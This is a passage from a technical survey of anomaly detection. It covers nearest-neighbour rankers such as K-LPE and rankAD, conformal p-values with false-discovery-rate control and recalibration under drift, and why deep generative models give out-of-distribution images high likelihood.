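The paper reports that K-LPE with α = 0.5 on USPS gave "false-positive 6.1%" and a false-alarm rate of 5.7 percent. This α is almost certainly a misprint for 0.05, since α = 0.5 should flag about half of the zeros. The 6.1 percent is probably the miss rate, because the paper elsewhere treats "false positive" and "false alarm" as synonyms. The test set fits this interpretation, since 6.1 percent is 2 of the 33 other digits and 5.7 percent is 21 of the 367 zeros. On this reading, K-LPE missed 2 anomalies and raised 21 false alarms, where 18 were expected at α = 0.05.

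### Training a faster ranker

K-LPE compares each new input with every training point, so it is slow when the training set is large. Root and colleagues' method, rankAD, avoids this by training a function to imitate K-LPE's ranking. It computes the neighbour score of every training point and sorts the points into three equal levels by score. It then trains a support vector machine on all pairs of points from different levels to find a function g that orders each pair correctly. To score a new input, it evaluates g once and finds the rank of the result among g's values at the training points.

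Two levels are too few because the function then learns only one density contour, as the earlier example with two Gaussian clusters showed. Using every distinct rank would make the function fit the noise in the neighbour distances. Three levels reduce computation only modestly, since with 2,000 training points about 1.3 million of the 2 million pairs come from different levels. Training on pairs also makes it possible to choose the kernel width using held-out pairs, without any anomalies.

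As printed, the algorithm flags the most normal inputs. It gives high values of g to points in dense regions, then scores an input by the share of training points with a higher g. An implementation has to reverse the final comparison.

Root and colleagues compared rankAD with an ideal detector on simulated data, using 600 training points from two Gaussian clusters and uniformly distributed anomalies. They measured AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random anomaly ranks as more unusual than a random normal input. The ideal detector, which used the true densities, scored 0.929, and rankAD with three levels and K = 20 scored 0.922. The neighbour distances that rankAD approximates scored between 0.919 and 0.925, depending on K, so the approximation had almost no effect on AUC.

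The next table gives AUC on eight larger datasets, each with 2,000 normal training examples. Isolation forest cuts the data at random and treats points isolated after only a few cuts as unusual. The last column shows how many times faster rankAD scored the test points than the method based on average neighbour distance.

| Dataset | rankAD | Neighbour distance | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | Speed-up |
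|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annthyroid | 0.844 | 0.753 | 0.856 | 0.681 | 6 |
| Forest Cover | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.853 | 0.869 | 8 |
| HTTP | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 59 |
| Mammography | 0.909 | 0.879 | 0.891 | 0.863 | 6 |
| Mulcross | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 5 |
| Satellite | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.812 | 0.774 | 3 |
| Shuttle | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.975 | 5 |
| SMTP | 0.934 | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.751 | 11 |

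Root and colleagues claim superior performance for rankAD on all eight datasets, but isolation forest did better on Annthyroid, and rankAD only tied with neighbour distance on HTTP and Mulcross. After allowing for sampling error of 2 to 5 percent, they describe rankAD's advantage over neighbour methods as marginal, which leaves the speed-up as the clearer gain.

### Whether the finite-sample bound holds

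Root and colleagues also state a bound on the error of rankAD's score, R̂(η), for a sample of any size n:

P(|R̂(η) − p(η)| ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

If this were true, the score from 600 examples would be within 0.05 of the true p-value with 95 percent probability, for any density and any number of features.

The bound relies on a proposition that the ranker with the lowest expected loss orders points by their density. The loss penalises pairs ranked in the wrong order. Root and colleagues infer that if one training point changes, the rankers trained before and after the change will both order points by density. The score then changes by at most 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality gives the bound.

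But a ranker trained on n examples minimises the loss on those examples plus a complexity penalty, and approaches the lowest expected loss only as n grows. With a finite sample it can put points in the wrong order, and changing one example can alter many comparisons. The derivation also needs the average score to equal p(η) exactly, which the theory establishes only in the limit. The bound therefore doesn't follow from the proposition. In the simulated example, the premise fails at n = 600, because the ranker did not match the ideal AUC of 0.929, as it would have if it had ordered every test point by density.

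The inequality as printed is also false for every odd n when p(η) = 0.5. The score is a multiple of 1/n, so it always differs from 0.5 by at least 1/(2n), but the inequality implies that the probability of a difference this large is less than 1. Multiplying the right-hand side by 2, as the two-sided form of McDiarmid's inequality requires, removes this contradiction but does not fix the larger gap in the argument.

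A separate theorem in the same paper avoids the problem by bounding only the false-alarm rate. It holds for every function in the class that rankAD searches, including functions that rank badly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of normal inputs that fall beyond the α threshold by a small margin is at most about

α + (2/n)(k + 1 + log₂(n/δ)),

where k measures the richness of the class. With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.6 percentage points if k is 0 and 11.6 points if k is 100. Root and colleagues do not compute k for their experiments. The theorem also says nothing about power, since a ranker that ignored the density could satisfy it.

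### Where nearest-neighbour detectors rank now

The main comparisons of 2026 do not name K-LPE or rankAD, but they do include plain nearest-neighbour detection (kNN), which ranks inputs as K-LPE does. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still counts kNN among the competitive baselines for tabular data. The newest competing methods are networks pretrained on synthetic tables, which can score a new dataset without further training. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such network, OutFormer, and tested it on ADBench, the standard collection of 57 datasets. OutFormer had the best average rank, but its lead over kNN was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

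*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, with 14 detectors run on 2,446 datasets in three groups. OddBench contains real anomalies such as fraud and equipment faults, OvRBench treats minority classes as anomalies, and SynBench is synthetic. One detector in these studies, DTE-NP, came out of research on diffusion models, but its score reduces to the average squared distance to the nearest neighbours.

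The table gives average ranks by AUC, where lower is better. The figures for the three new groups cover their public datasets.

| Benchmark | Detectors | kNN | DTE-NP | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBench | 12 | 5.05 | 5.12 | OutFormer, 4.02 |
| OddBench | 14 | 6.10 | 5.44 | DTE-NP, 5.44 |
| OvRBench | 14 | 6.01 | 5.85 | Gaussian mixtures, 5.66 |
| SynBench | 14 | 6.52 | 5.84 | Gaussian mixtures, 3.09 |

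Methods based on neighbour distances still rank at or near the top on real data. Across all 2,446 datasets, DTE-NP comes fourth and kNN fifth, behind two pretrained networks and an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, which flags inputs with low estimated density. Much of that gap comes from the synthetic datasets. OutFormer's result there deserves some caution, because its training data came from the same families of synthetic distributions and anomalies as SynBench. By AUPRC, a measure that gives more weight to the inputs ranked as most unusual, kNN falls to seventh overall and OutFormer comes first.

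Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues argue that ADBench makes neighbour methods look better than they are. The detectors that do best on it either measure distance across all features or learn from anomalies that resemble Gaussian noise, which suggests that its anomalies stand out in many features at once. An anomaly confined to a few features changes the total distance much less.

These rankings also depend on clean training data. Suppose we add two faulty readings, 8 and 8.2, to the five training points from the first example. A new fault at 8.1 now has a neighbour at distance 0.1, so with K = 1 its score is 1, the most normal value possible. Raising K to 3 brings in a neighbour from outside the pair and lowers the score to 0.29, but a larger cluster of faults would make the new fault look normal again.

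Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, compared 18 detectors on 47 ADBench datasets, using clean and contaminated training data. With clean training data, kNN had the best average rank and a mean AUC of 0.851. When the training data contained anomalies at the same rate as the test data, its AUC fell to 0.739, while isolation forest's fell only from 0.796 to 0.764. Their own best detector, which measures neighbour distances in a pretrained network's features and relies less on isolated training points, scored 0.859 with clean training data and 0.800 with contaminated training data.

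## Guaranteeing the false-alarm rate with calibration data

K-LPE's score approaches the true p-value only as the sample grows, and its finite-sample bound asks for about 10¹⁷ examples. One extra step controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size, with K-LPE or any other score. The user sets aside n normal examples, called the calibration set, and trains the detector on the rest. Let s(x) be the detector's score, with higher values for more unusual inputs. The conformal p-value of a new input η is

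p̂(η) = (1 + number of calibration examples with s(xi) ≥ s(η)) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags η if p̂(η) ≤ α. This is the ideal p-value with a rank in place of the unknown probability. With nine calibration examples, for instance, an input that outscores all but two has a p-value of 0.3.

### The rank argument

The guarantee requires a normal input to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent.

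1. Suppose η is normal. The user fixed the score function before seeing η or the calibration examples, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.
2. If no two scores are equal, η is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking.
3. The p-value is k/(n + 1) exactly when η has the k-th highest score, so each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 has probability 1/(n + 1).
4. The number of these values at or below α is α(n + 1), rounded down. Dividing by n + 1 gives the false-alarm rate, which is therefore at most α.

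Ties can only raise the p-value, so they cannot push the false-alarm rate above α.

The proof does not depend on a density, a volume or the quality of the score. The same argument supports conformal prediction, which attaches a margin of error to a model's predictions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly and the sample is small.

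The proof requires calibration examples that were not used in training. Like the kernel density estimate, a detector tends to score its own training examples as more normal than new inputs, so calibrating on them would produce too many false alarms.

Rounding can make the false-alarm rate slightly lower than α. With α = 0.05, the rate is exactly 5 percent for 99 calibration examples, but 1/31, or 3.2 percent, for 30. Replacing the 1 in the p-value's numerator with a random number between 0 and 1 makes the rate exactly α, much as random tie-breaking did for flat densities.

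### Validity from calibration, power from the score

Suppose f0(x) = 2x, anomalies are uniform between 0 and 1, and the calibration set has 99 examples. At α = 0.05, a score that treats low readings as unusual catches 21.8 percent of the anomalies on average, close to the maximum of 22.4 percent possible when f0 is known. A score that treats high readings as unusual catches 2.5 percent, and a random score that ignores the reading catches 5 percent. All three have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5 percent.

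Calibration uses only normal examples, so it cannot be used to tell which of these scores is best. It also cannot improve a bad score, because the conformal p-value never reverses the order of two inputs. Power still depends on how closely the score's ranking of inputs matches the ranking by the likelihood ratio f1/f0.

### How many calibration examples are enough

With n calibration examples, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1). A detector with α = 0.05 therefore needs at least 19 calibration examples to flag anything, and one with α = 0.0001 needs at least 9,999.

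These minimum sizes give a poor guarantee in practice, because the rank argument averages over calibration sets as well as new inputs, while a user normally keeps one calibration set. Let ℓ be α(n + 1), rounded down. The detector flags inputs that score above the ℓ-th highest calibration score, so its realised false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs above that score. This share behaves like the ℓ-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. The table shows the effect at α = 0.05.

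| Calibration examples | Distribution of the realised rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(1, 19) | 0.048 | 23% |
| 99 | Beta(5, 95) | 0.022 | 13% |
| 999 | Beta(50, 950) | 0.007 | under 0.1% |
| 9,999 | Beta(500, 9500) | 0.002 | practically zero |

The standard deviation of the realised false-alarm rate, as a fraction of α, is roughly 1/√(nα), so it depends on the number of calibration examples beyond the threshold, which is about nα. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that even with 1,600 calibration examples, a detector set to 1 percent may well have a realised rate above 1.5 percent. With α = 0.0001 and the minimum of 9,999 examples, the threshold depends on a single score, and the standard deviation is as large as the rate.

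### A million inputs and a hundred novelties

Even when a detector's false-alarm rate is exactly α, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a detector with α = 0.01 and a power of 0.9 receives a million inputs, of which 100 are novel. It raises about 10,000 false alarms and 90 true ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true.

Lowering α makes a larger share of alarms genuine but reduces power. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow the standard bell curve and those of novel inputs follow the same curve centred on 3.6. The power is then 0.9 at α = 0.01. For nine alarms in ten to be genuine, α has to fall to about 0.0000016. At that level, the detector raises one or two false alarms and catches only about 15 of the 100 novel inputs. A conformal p-value that small also requires more than 600,000 calibration examples.

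An operator who must investigate every alarm may therefore prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Given p-values for a batch of m inputs and a target q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. This works because flagging every input with a p-value at or below t should produce at most about mt false alarms. If it produces k alarms in total, the false share is at most about mt/k, which equals q when t = qk/m.

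### P-values that share a calibration set

The usual proof for this procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values computed from the same calibration set are dependent. If the set happens to contain unusually high scores, every new input looks more normal than it should. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two normal inputs is 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.001 for n = 1,000.

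Even a correlation this small can invalidate a test that adds up many p-values. Fisher's combination test checks whether a batch contains any anomalies by summing −2 log p over its inputs. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the variance of this sum is about four times what it would be if the p-values were independent. Bates and colleagues prove that, for large samples at this ratio, a test meant to raise a false alarm on 5 percent of clean batches does so on 20.5 percent. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7 percent. They also derive a corrected version of the test.

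The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate when p-values are positively dependent, which roughly means that a higher p-value for one normal input never makes high p-values for the others less likely. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have this property when scores are continuous and the normal inputs are independent of one another and of the other data. The false discovery rate is then at most q times the share of normal inputs in the batch. Storey's correction estimates that share and raises the target accordingly. The false discovery rate still stays at or below q with this correction, although positive dependence alone would not ensure this.

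### A guarantee for the calibration set at hand

The guarantee on the false discovery rate again holds only on average over calibration sets, so Bates and colleagues construct calibration-conditional p-values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, these p-values keep the false-alarm rate at or below t for all thresholds t simultaneously.

The method keeps the ranking and enlarges the p-values. It replaces i/(n + 1) with a larger number bi. These numbers are chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers is at most bi for every i. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, one version raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. A simpler bound adds the same amount to every p-value. Its formula gives a smallest p-value of about 0.04 (the paper prints "> 0.1"), which would make small false-alarm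 rates unattainable.

Bates and colleagues measured the downside on real datasets, using isolation forest as the detector, a target false discovery rate of 20 percent, Storey's correction and δ = 0.1. One in ten test inputs was an anomaly. The last two columns give the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across random choices of training and calibration data.

| Dataset | Power, ordinary p-values | Power, conditional p-values | False discovery rate, ordinary | False discovery rate, conditional |
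|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| KDDCup99 | 75.4% | 68.4% | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
| Cover | 1.2% | 0.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% |

The stronger guarantee reduces power only slightly when the score separates anomalies well, but removes most of it when the score does not. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, found the same pattern, with greater losses of power, when anomalies were rarer and batches smaller. They combined eight datasets with three detectors and tested batches of 100 inputs with five anomalies each, using 2,000 calibration examples and a target false discovery rate of 10 percent. With ordinary p-values, the false discovery rate exceeded the target for a median of 37 percent of calibration sets. A conditional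 adjustment cut that share to at most 5 percent for every combination of dataset and detector, but median power fell from 10.3 to 0.7 percent.

### When no detector could succeed

Some combinations of calibration size, batch size and target rate leave little power, however good the detector is. With n calibration examples, no conformal p-value is below 1/(n + 1), so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can flag k of m test inputs at a target false discovery rate of q only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ qk/m. With 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 test inputs and a target of 10 percent, it must flag at least ten inputs or none. If the batch contains five anomalies, even a score that ranks all five above every normal input has a power of only 3.1 percent, because the procedure flags them only when enough normal inputs also receive very small p-values. With ten anomalies ranked the same way, it flags them all.

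Once the calibration set is large enough, the number of anomalies detected depends mostly on how the score ranks the most extreme inputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores with the same AUC of 0.9, in batches where 5 percent of inputs were anomalies. The score that placed some anomalies beyond almost every normal input found 49.5 percent of the anomalies, while the score that ranked most anomalies as only moderately unusual found 0.02 percent.

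The results on real datasets were similar. On Pendigits, isolation forest had an AUC of 0.970 but a power of 4.2 percent, while on Satellite a histogram-based detector had an AUC of 0.867 and a power of 33.5 percent. Across the 24 combinations, power had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUC and 0.92 with the share of anomalies scoring above 99.5 percent of normal inputs. The AUC comparisons of nearest-neighbour detectors are therefore also of limited use to someone who needs a very low false-alarm rate. Doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 changed power by a median of only 0.2 percentage points, so most of these detectors needed a better score rather than more calibration data.

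The chance of flagging an anomaly also depends on the size of its batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach kept one anomaly and its p-value fixed while adding normal inputs to its batch. As the batch grew from 10 to 100 inputs, the median chance of flagging the anomaly fell from 22–33 percent to 4–9 percent, depending on the detector. Users therefore have to choose the batches before they see the p-values, or they could obtain an alarm by regrouping the inputs.

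### Choosing the threshold after seeing the alarms

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not cover a target q chosen after seeing the results, as when an analyst gets few alarms at 5 percent and switches to 10 percent. Even with a fixed target, it limits only the average share of alarms that are false, and the share in a particular batch may exceed that limit. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) provides a bound on the actual share that holds, with a chosen probability, at every threshold simultaneously.

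Their method relies on the fact that the joint distribution of normal inputs' p-values depends only on the number of calibration examples and the number of inputs. A computer can therefore simulate it with uniform random numbers, without using the data or the detector. The method uses many simulations to find an upper limit, for each threshold, on the number of normal inputs with p-values below it. With a probability of, say, 90 percent, these limits hold at all thresholds at once. If the limit is 30 at some threshold and the detector raises 100 alarms there, at most 30 percent of the alarms are false. Because the limits hold together, the analyst can look at every threshold before choosing one.

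In a simulation with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, a tenth of them anomalies, the bound held at all thresholds in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. Song and colleagues also imitated an analyst who screened pairs of drugs and biological targets, raising q by 5 percentage points at a time until the procedure selected at least 5 percent of the pairs. The final q understated the true share of false selections, while their bound stayed above that share. Because the bound covers every threshold at once, it can be loose at any single one.

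### Using the time or place of an input

Anomalies often cluster. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) analyses a set of network-traffic records in which attacks were concentrated in certain working hours, with none in the 9 a.m. or 5 p.m. groups. A detector should gain power by dividing each p-value by a weight that is larger in riskier hours. But if the detector learns the weights from the test inputs, it treats those inputs differently from the calibration examples, and the ordinary rank argument no longer applies.

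Sun and colleagues restore the guarantee by pairing every test input with an extra normal example, its mirror, and giving both the same weight. They learn the weights by a rule whose result would not change if the two members of any pair swapped places. If the test input is normal, either member of the pair is then equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value. Call the member with the smaller value the winner. The number of winning mirrors with values at or below t estimates how many normal test inputs win there, so the method estimates the false share as

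(1 + winning mirrors at or below t) / (winning test inputs at or below t).

It flags the winning test inputs up to the largest t that keeps this ratio at or below q. The procedure controls the false discovery rate for any sample size, and the proof assumes only the symmetry within pairs.

In the traffic data, which had 1,000 attacks among 8,000 to 26,000 normal records, using the hour of day increased the number of attacks found, especially when attacks were rarest. But the method needs many normal examples. For a test set of 27,000 records, 27,000 of the 30,000 available normal examples serve as mirrors, leaving 3,000 for training and calibration. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method also flags either no inputs or at least 20 when the target is 5 percent.

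### When normal inputs drift

All these guarantees assume that normal inputs seen in use resemble the calibration examples. A new camera, a change of season or a worn part can alter the nominal distribution without producing anything the user would call an anomaly. The rank argument then fails, because a new normal input is no longer equally likely to have each rank.

Suppose the calibration data have density f0(x) = 2x between 0 and 1, and the detector flags readings below 0.224. If normal readings drift until they are uniform between 0 and 1, the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 22.4 percent. If their density becomes 3x² instead, the rate falls to 1.1 percent, and the detector flags normal readings less often than the user intended, without any visible sign. Adding calibration data from before the drift doesn't correct either error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the old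 threshold.

If the new nominal density g0 is known, weighting can correct the p-value. Each calibration example receives the weight w(x) = g0(x)/f0(x), so examples of a kind that has become more common count for more. The weighted p-value is

(w(η) + total weight of calibration examples with s(xi) ≥ s(η)) / (w(η) + total weight of all calibration examples).

With the correct weights, the method again controls the false-alarm rate on average. For the drift from 2x to a uniform density, the weight is 1/(2x). With a large calibration set, the threshold then moves from 0.224 to 0.05, the correct value for the uniform density.

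Weighting cannot make up for missing calibration examples. Under the old density, only one reading in 400 lies below 0.05, so 1,000 calibration examples include about two or three such readings. The smallest attainable p-value also depends on the input's own weight. A reading of 0.05 has weight 10, so with 99 calibration examples whose weights total about 99, its p-value cannot fall below 10/109, or 0.092. The detector therefore cannot flag it at α = 0.05, although without drift 19 calibration examples would be enough to make flagging possible. If normal inputs now appear where the old density was zero, weighting cannot help because there are no calibration examples there to reweight.

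Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg has no general finite-sample guarantee with weighted p-values, so Hennhöfer and Preisach used a modified procedure developed by Jin and Candès. In practice, users have to estimate the weights. If the estimates are wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, the bound on the modified procedure's false discovery rate in a large batch is about 2.25 (1.5²) times the target.

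The value of weighting depends on the size of the drift. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's tests with mild drift, median power was 9.9 percent without weights, 8.1 percent with the correct weights and 5.2 percent with estimated ones, and the unweighted procedure seldom clearly exceeded its target false discovery rate. Under stronger drift, the unweighted procedure's median false discovery rate was 2.48 times the target, and its rate was clearly above the target for 15 of the 24 combinations.

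Recalibration is simpler when normal examples from after the drift are available. The user keeps the detector, scores n of these examples, and computes new p-values from their scores. This restores the original guarantee as long as normal inputs stay exchangeable with the new examples, even if they fall where the old density was zero. It does not restore power, because the score still ranks inputs by what was unusual before the drift. If the drift continues, the user must choose between a short recent window, which makes the realised false-alarm rate erratic, and a long one, which includes outdated examples.

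Someone also has to confirm that the fresh examples are normal. Suppose 10 of 99 calibration examples are unnoticed anomalies that score higher than every normal input. At α = 0.05, the detector flags a new anomaly from the same source only if at most four of those ten score at least as high. This happens with probability 5/11, or about 45 percent, whereas with a clean calibration set the detector would catch every such anomaly. Estimating weights from unchecked recent inputs carries a similar risk, because a kind of anomaly that has become common gets a large weight and therefore larger p-values.

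A batch of recent inputs can show that the data have changed. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) combines the conformal p-values of a batch to test whether the share of foreign data in it exceeds a limit set by the user. The test was designed for buyers of data, such as a hospital that wants X-ray images from other hospitals whose machines may differ from its own. An operator could also use it to detect that a detector's calibration is out of date. But drift and a wave of anomalies can change the p-values in the same way, so someone has to inspect the inputs before deciding whether to recalibrate the detector or act on its alarms.

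## High density and typicality in many dimensions

Calibration controls the false-alarm rate of any score, but an image detector also needs a score that ranks foreign images as unusual. The minimum volume rule uses the density as this score. A generative model is a network that learns the distribution of its training data and can produce new examples. It can also compute or approximate the density of an image, called the image's likelihood. In 1994, Bishop proposed flagging inputs with low likelihood.

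Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found a problem with this plan in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs, then compared its likelihoods for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, or a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high for the house numbers.

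The same reversal appeared when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when they replaced Glow with two other kinds of generative model. Neither averaging five models nor stopping training early removed it. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A model trained on house numbers did not show the reversal and gave photographs a lower density than house numbers.

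A detector that uses such a model to flag low-density inputs accepts the house numbers and flags detailed photographs instead. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) repeated the test with a newer type of flow and found an AUC of 0.105, where guessing would give 0.5.

### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

In many dimensions, samples can fall far from the point where the density is highest. For example, 1,000 independent measurements that each follow the standard bell curve form a point in 1,000 dimensions, and the density is highest at the centre, where every measurement is 0. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is usually close to √1000, or about 31.6. Squares above and below the average mostly offset each other, so 95 percent of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre.

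The density is still highest at the centre, where it is e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times the density at distance 31.6. The p-value of the centre is therefore 1, the most normal value possible. But the probability that a sample lies within 20 of the centre is below 10⁻⁶⁸.

The region near the centre holds almost no probability because its volume is so small. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball with half the radius has 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. The density is far higher near the centre than further out, but not by enough to make up for the difference in volume.

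Information theory has a name for the region where samples do fall. Let H be the entropy, the average of −log f0(X) over normal inputs. The typical set consists of all points x with

|−log f0(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small ε. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the left side equals ½|r² − d|, where r is the distance from the centre, so the typical set is a thin shell around r = √d. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample resembles it.

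### Why the minimum volume set includes the centre

These results are consistent with the optimality proof. For the 1,000 measurements, the minimum volume set at α = 0.05 is a ball of radius 32.8. The shell from 30.2 to 33.0 also holds 95 percent of the probability, but its volume is about 960 times as large. Removing the middle reduces the volume by a fraction of only about 10⁻³⁸, while moving the outer edge from 32.8 to 33.0 multiplies it by several hundred. Anomalies spread evenly by volume practically never fall near the centre, so accepting the centre has practically no effect on how many of them a detector catches.

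Real anomalies may well fall where the density is highest. For example, a camera with its lens cap on returns nearly the same image every time, and that image may lie in this region. The table compares the minimum volume rule with a rule that flags the 2.5 percent of normal samples with the lowest density and the 2.5 percent with the highest.

| Anomalies in 1,000 dimensions | Power, flagging low density | Power, flagging both extremes |
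|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1.1 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.9 | under 0.001% | 99.7% |
| All at the centre | 0% | 100% |
| Normal samples with every minus sign removed | 5% | 5% |

With a single measurement, catching the sensor stuck near 0 meant using the entire allowed false-alarm rate on a narrow strip. In 1,000 dimensions, flagging everything within 20 of the centre catches this kind of fault and adds less than 10⁻⁶⁸ to the false-alarm rate.

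The last row shows a limit of both rules. Its anomalies are easy to recognise, because a normal sample has 1,000 positive values with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But removing the signs leaves the distance from the centre, and therefore the density, unchanged, so no rule based on density alone can tell these anomalies from normal samples.

### Rival explanations of the reversal

The 2019 paper proposed that images of house numbers, like the centre of the Gaussian, have high density but lie outside the typical set. Samples from the CIFAR-10 model never looked like house numbers. Similarly, an all-black image had the highest density of any image tested on the clothing model, but the model never generated one. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalised typicality test worked well in the same settings, and concluded that the failures of likelihood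 are not conclusive evidence that a model is badly calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues blamed estimation error instead. They argued that if the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs is zero at images of house numbers, a model that assigns those images a high density is wrong.

The likelihoods from 2018 suggest how both sides can be right. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave them 2.057 bits per dimension, 0.332 fewer than the model trained on photographs did. Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference comes to about 1,020 bits. A model of photographs could therefore give house numbers the observed density by assigning them only 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its probability, or about 10⁻³⁰⁷. Nobody would ever see this error in samples, and it would have practically no effect on the likelihood of the training photographs. Training on more photographs would provide almost no signal to correct it.

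A third explanation is that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity published by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Write D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H for entropy, and let P1 be the distribution of foreign inputs. The average log-density of normal inputs minus that of foreign inputs equals

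D(P1‖model) − D(P0‖model) + H(P1) − H(P0).

A detector needs this difference to be positive. The first term measures how foreign the inputs are to the model, and it always raises the difference. The entropies measure how varied and detailed each collection is, and they lower the difference whenever the foreign inputs are simpler. If we approximate the true distribution of house numbers with the model trained on them, and count the small second term with the entropy of the photographs, the first term contributes +0.33 bits per dimension and the entropies contribute −1.41, which add up to the observed gap of −1.08.

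Several experiments support this account:

- Serrà and colleagues found in 2020, as Bomatter and colleagues recount, that likelihood correlates strongly with how small a file an image compresses to.
- The 2018 paper approximated the likelihood gap for flows that stretch volume equally everywhere. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, and the approximation then predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the network's parameters. This resembles the second row of the table above. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey also raised the likelihood of both collections.
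- Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar effect in bacterial DNA. The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, a coarse statistic that ranges from 16.5 to 75 percent across bacteria. Likelihood separated known from unknown classes of bacteria with an AUC of only 0.626.
- Kim and Yoon added faint random noise to the house numbers. As the noise grew, the AUC of plain likelihood climbed from near 0 to near 1, although the pictures still showed house numbers.

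The noise experiment is the most direct of these, but it does not fully isolate the effect of simplicity, because noise also makes an image less like a clean photograph.

Kamkari and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the troublesome images lie close to surfaces of low dimension. Near such a surface, inputs can vary freely in only a few directions, so the region around it has very little volume. A region 0.001 wide in ten directions and 1 wide in all the others has volume 10⁻³⁰. Even at 10²⁰ times the density of a region 1 wide in every direction, it holds only 10⁻¹⁰ as much probability. Kamkari and colleagues' rule accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high, according to *OOD Detection with immature Models*. Bomatter and colleagues point out that estimating that dimension takes too much computation for the newest flows.

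These accounts overlap more than they appear to in the debate. Simple images vary in few ways and fill little volume, so a model can give them a very high density while assigning them almost no total probability.

### The two-sided typicality test

If an anomaly's density can be too high as well as too low, a detector can flag both cases. The typicality test in the 2019 paper does this for a batch of M inputs.

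1. Average −log f0 over the training examples, using the model's density. This estimates the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M examples, with replacement, from normal data kept out of training. For each batch, compute the distance between its average −log f0 and the estimated entropy.
3. Set the threshold so that a share α of these distances exceed it. (The paper writes α = 0.99 for the confidence level, which is α = 0.01 here.)
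4. Flag a new batch if its own distance exceeds the threshold.

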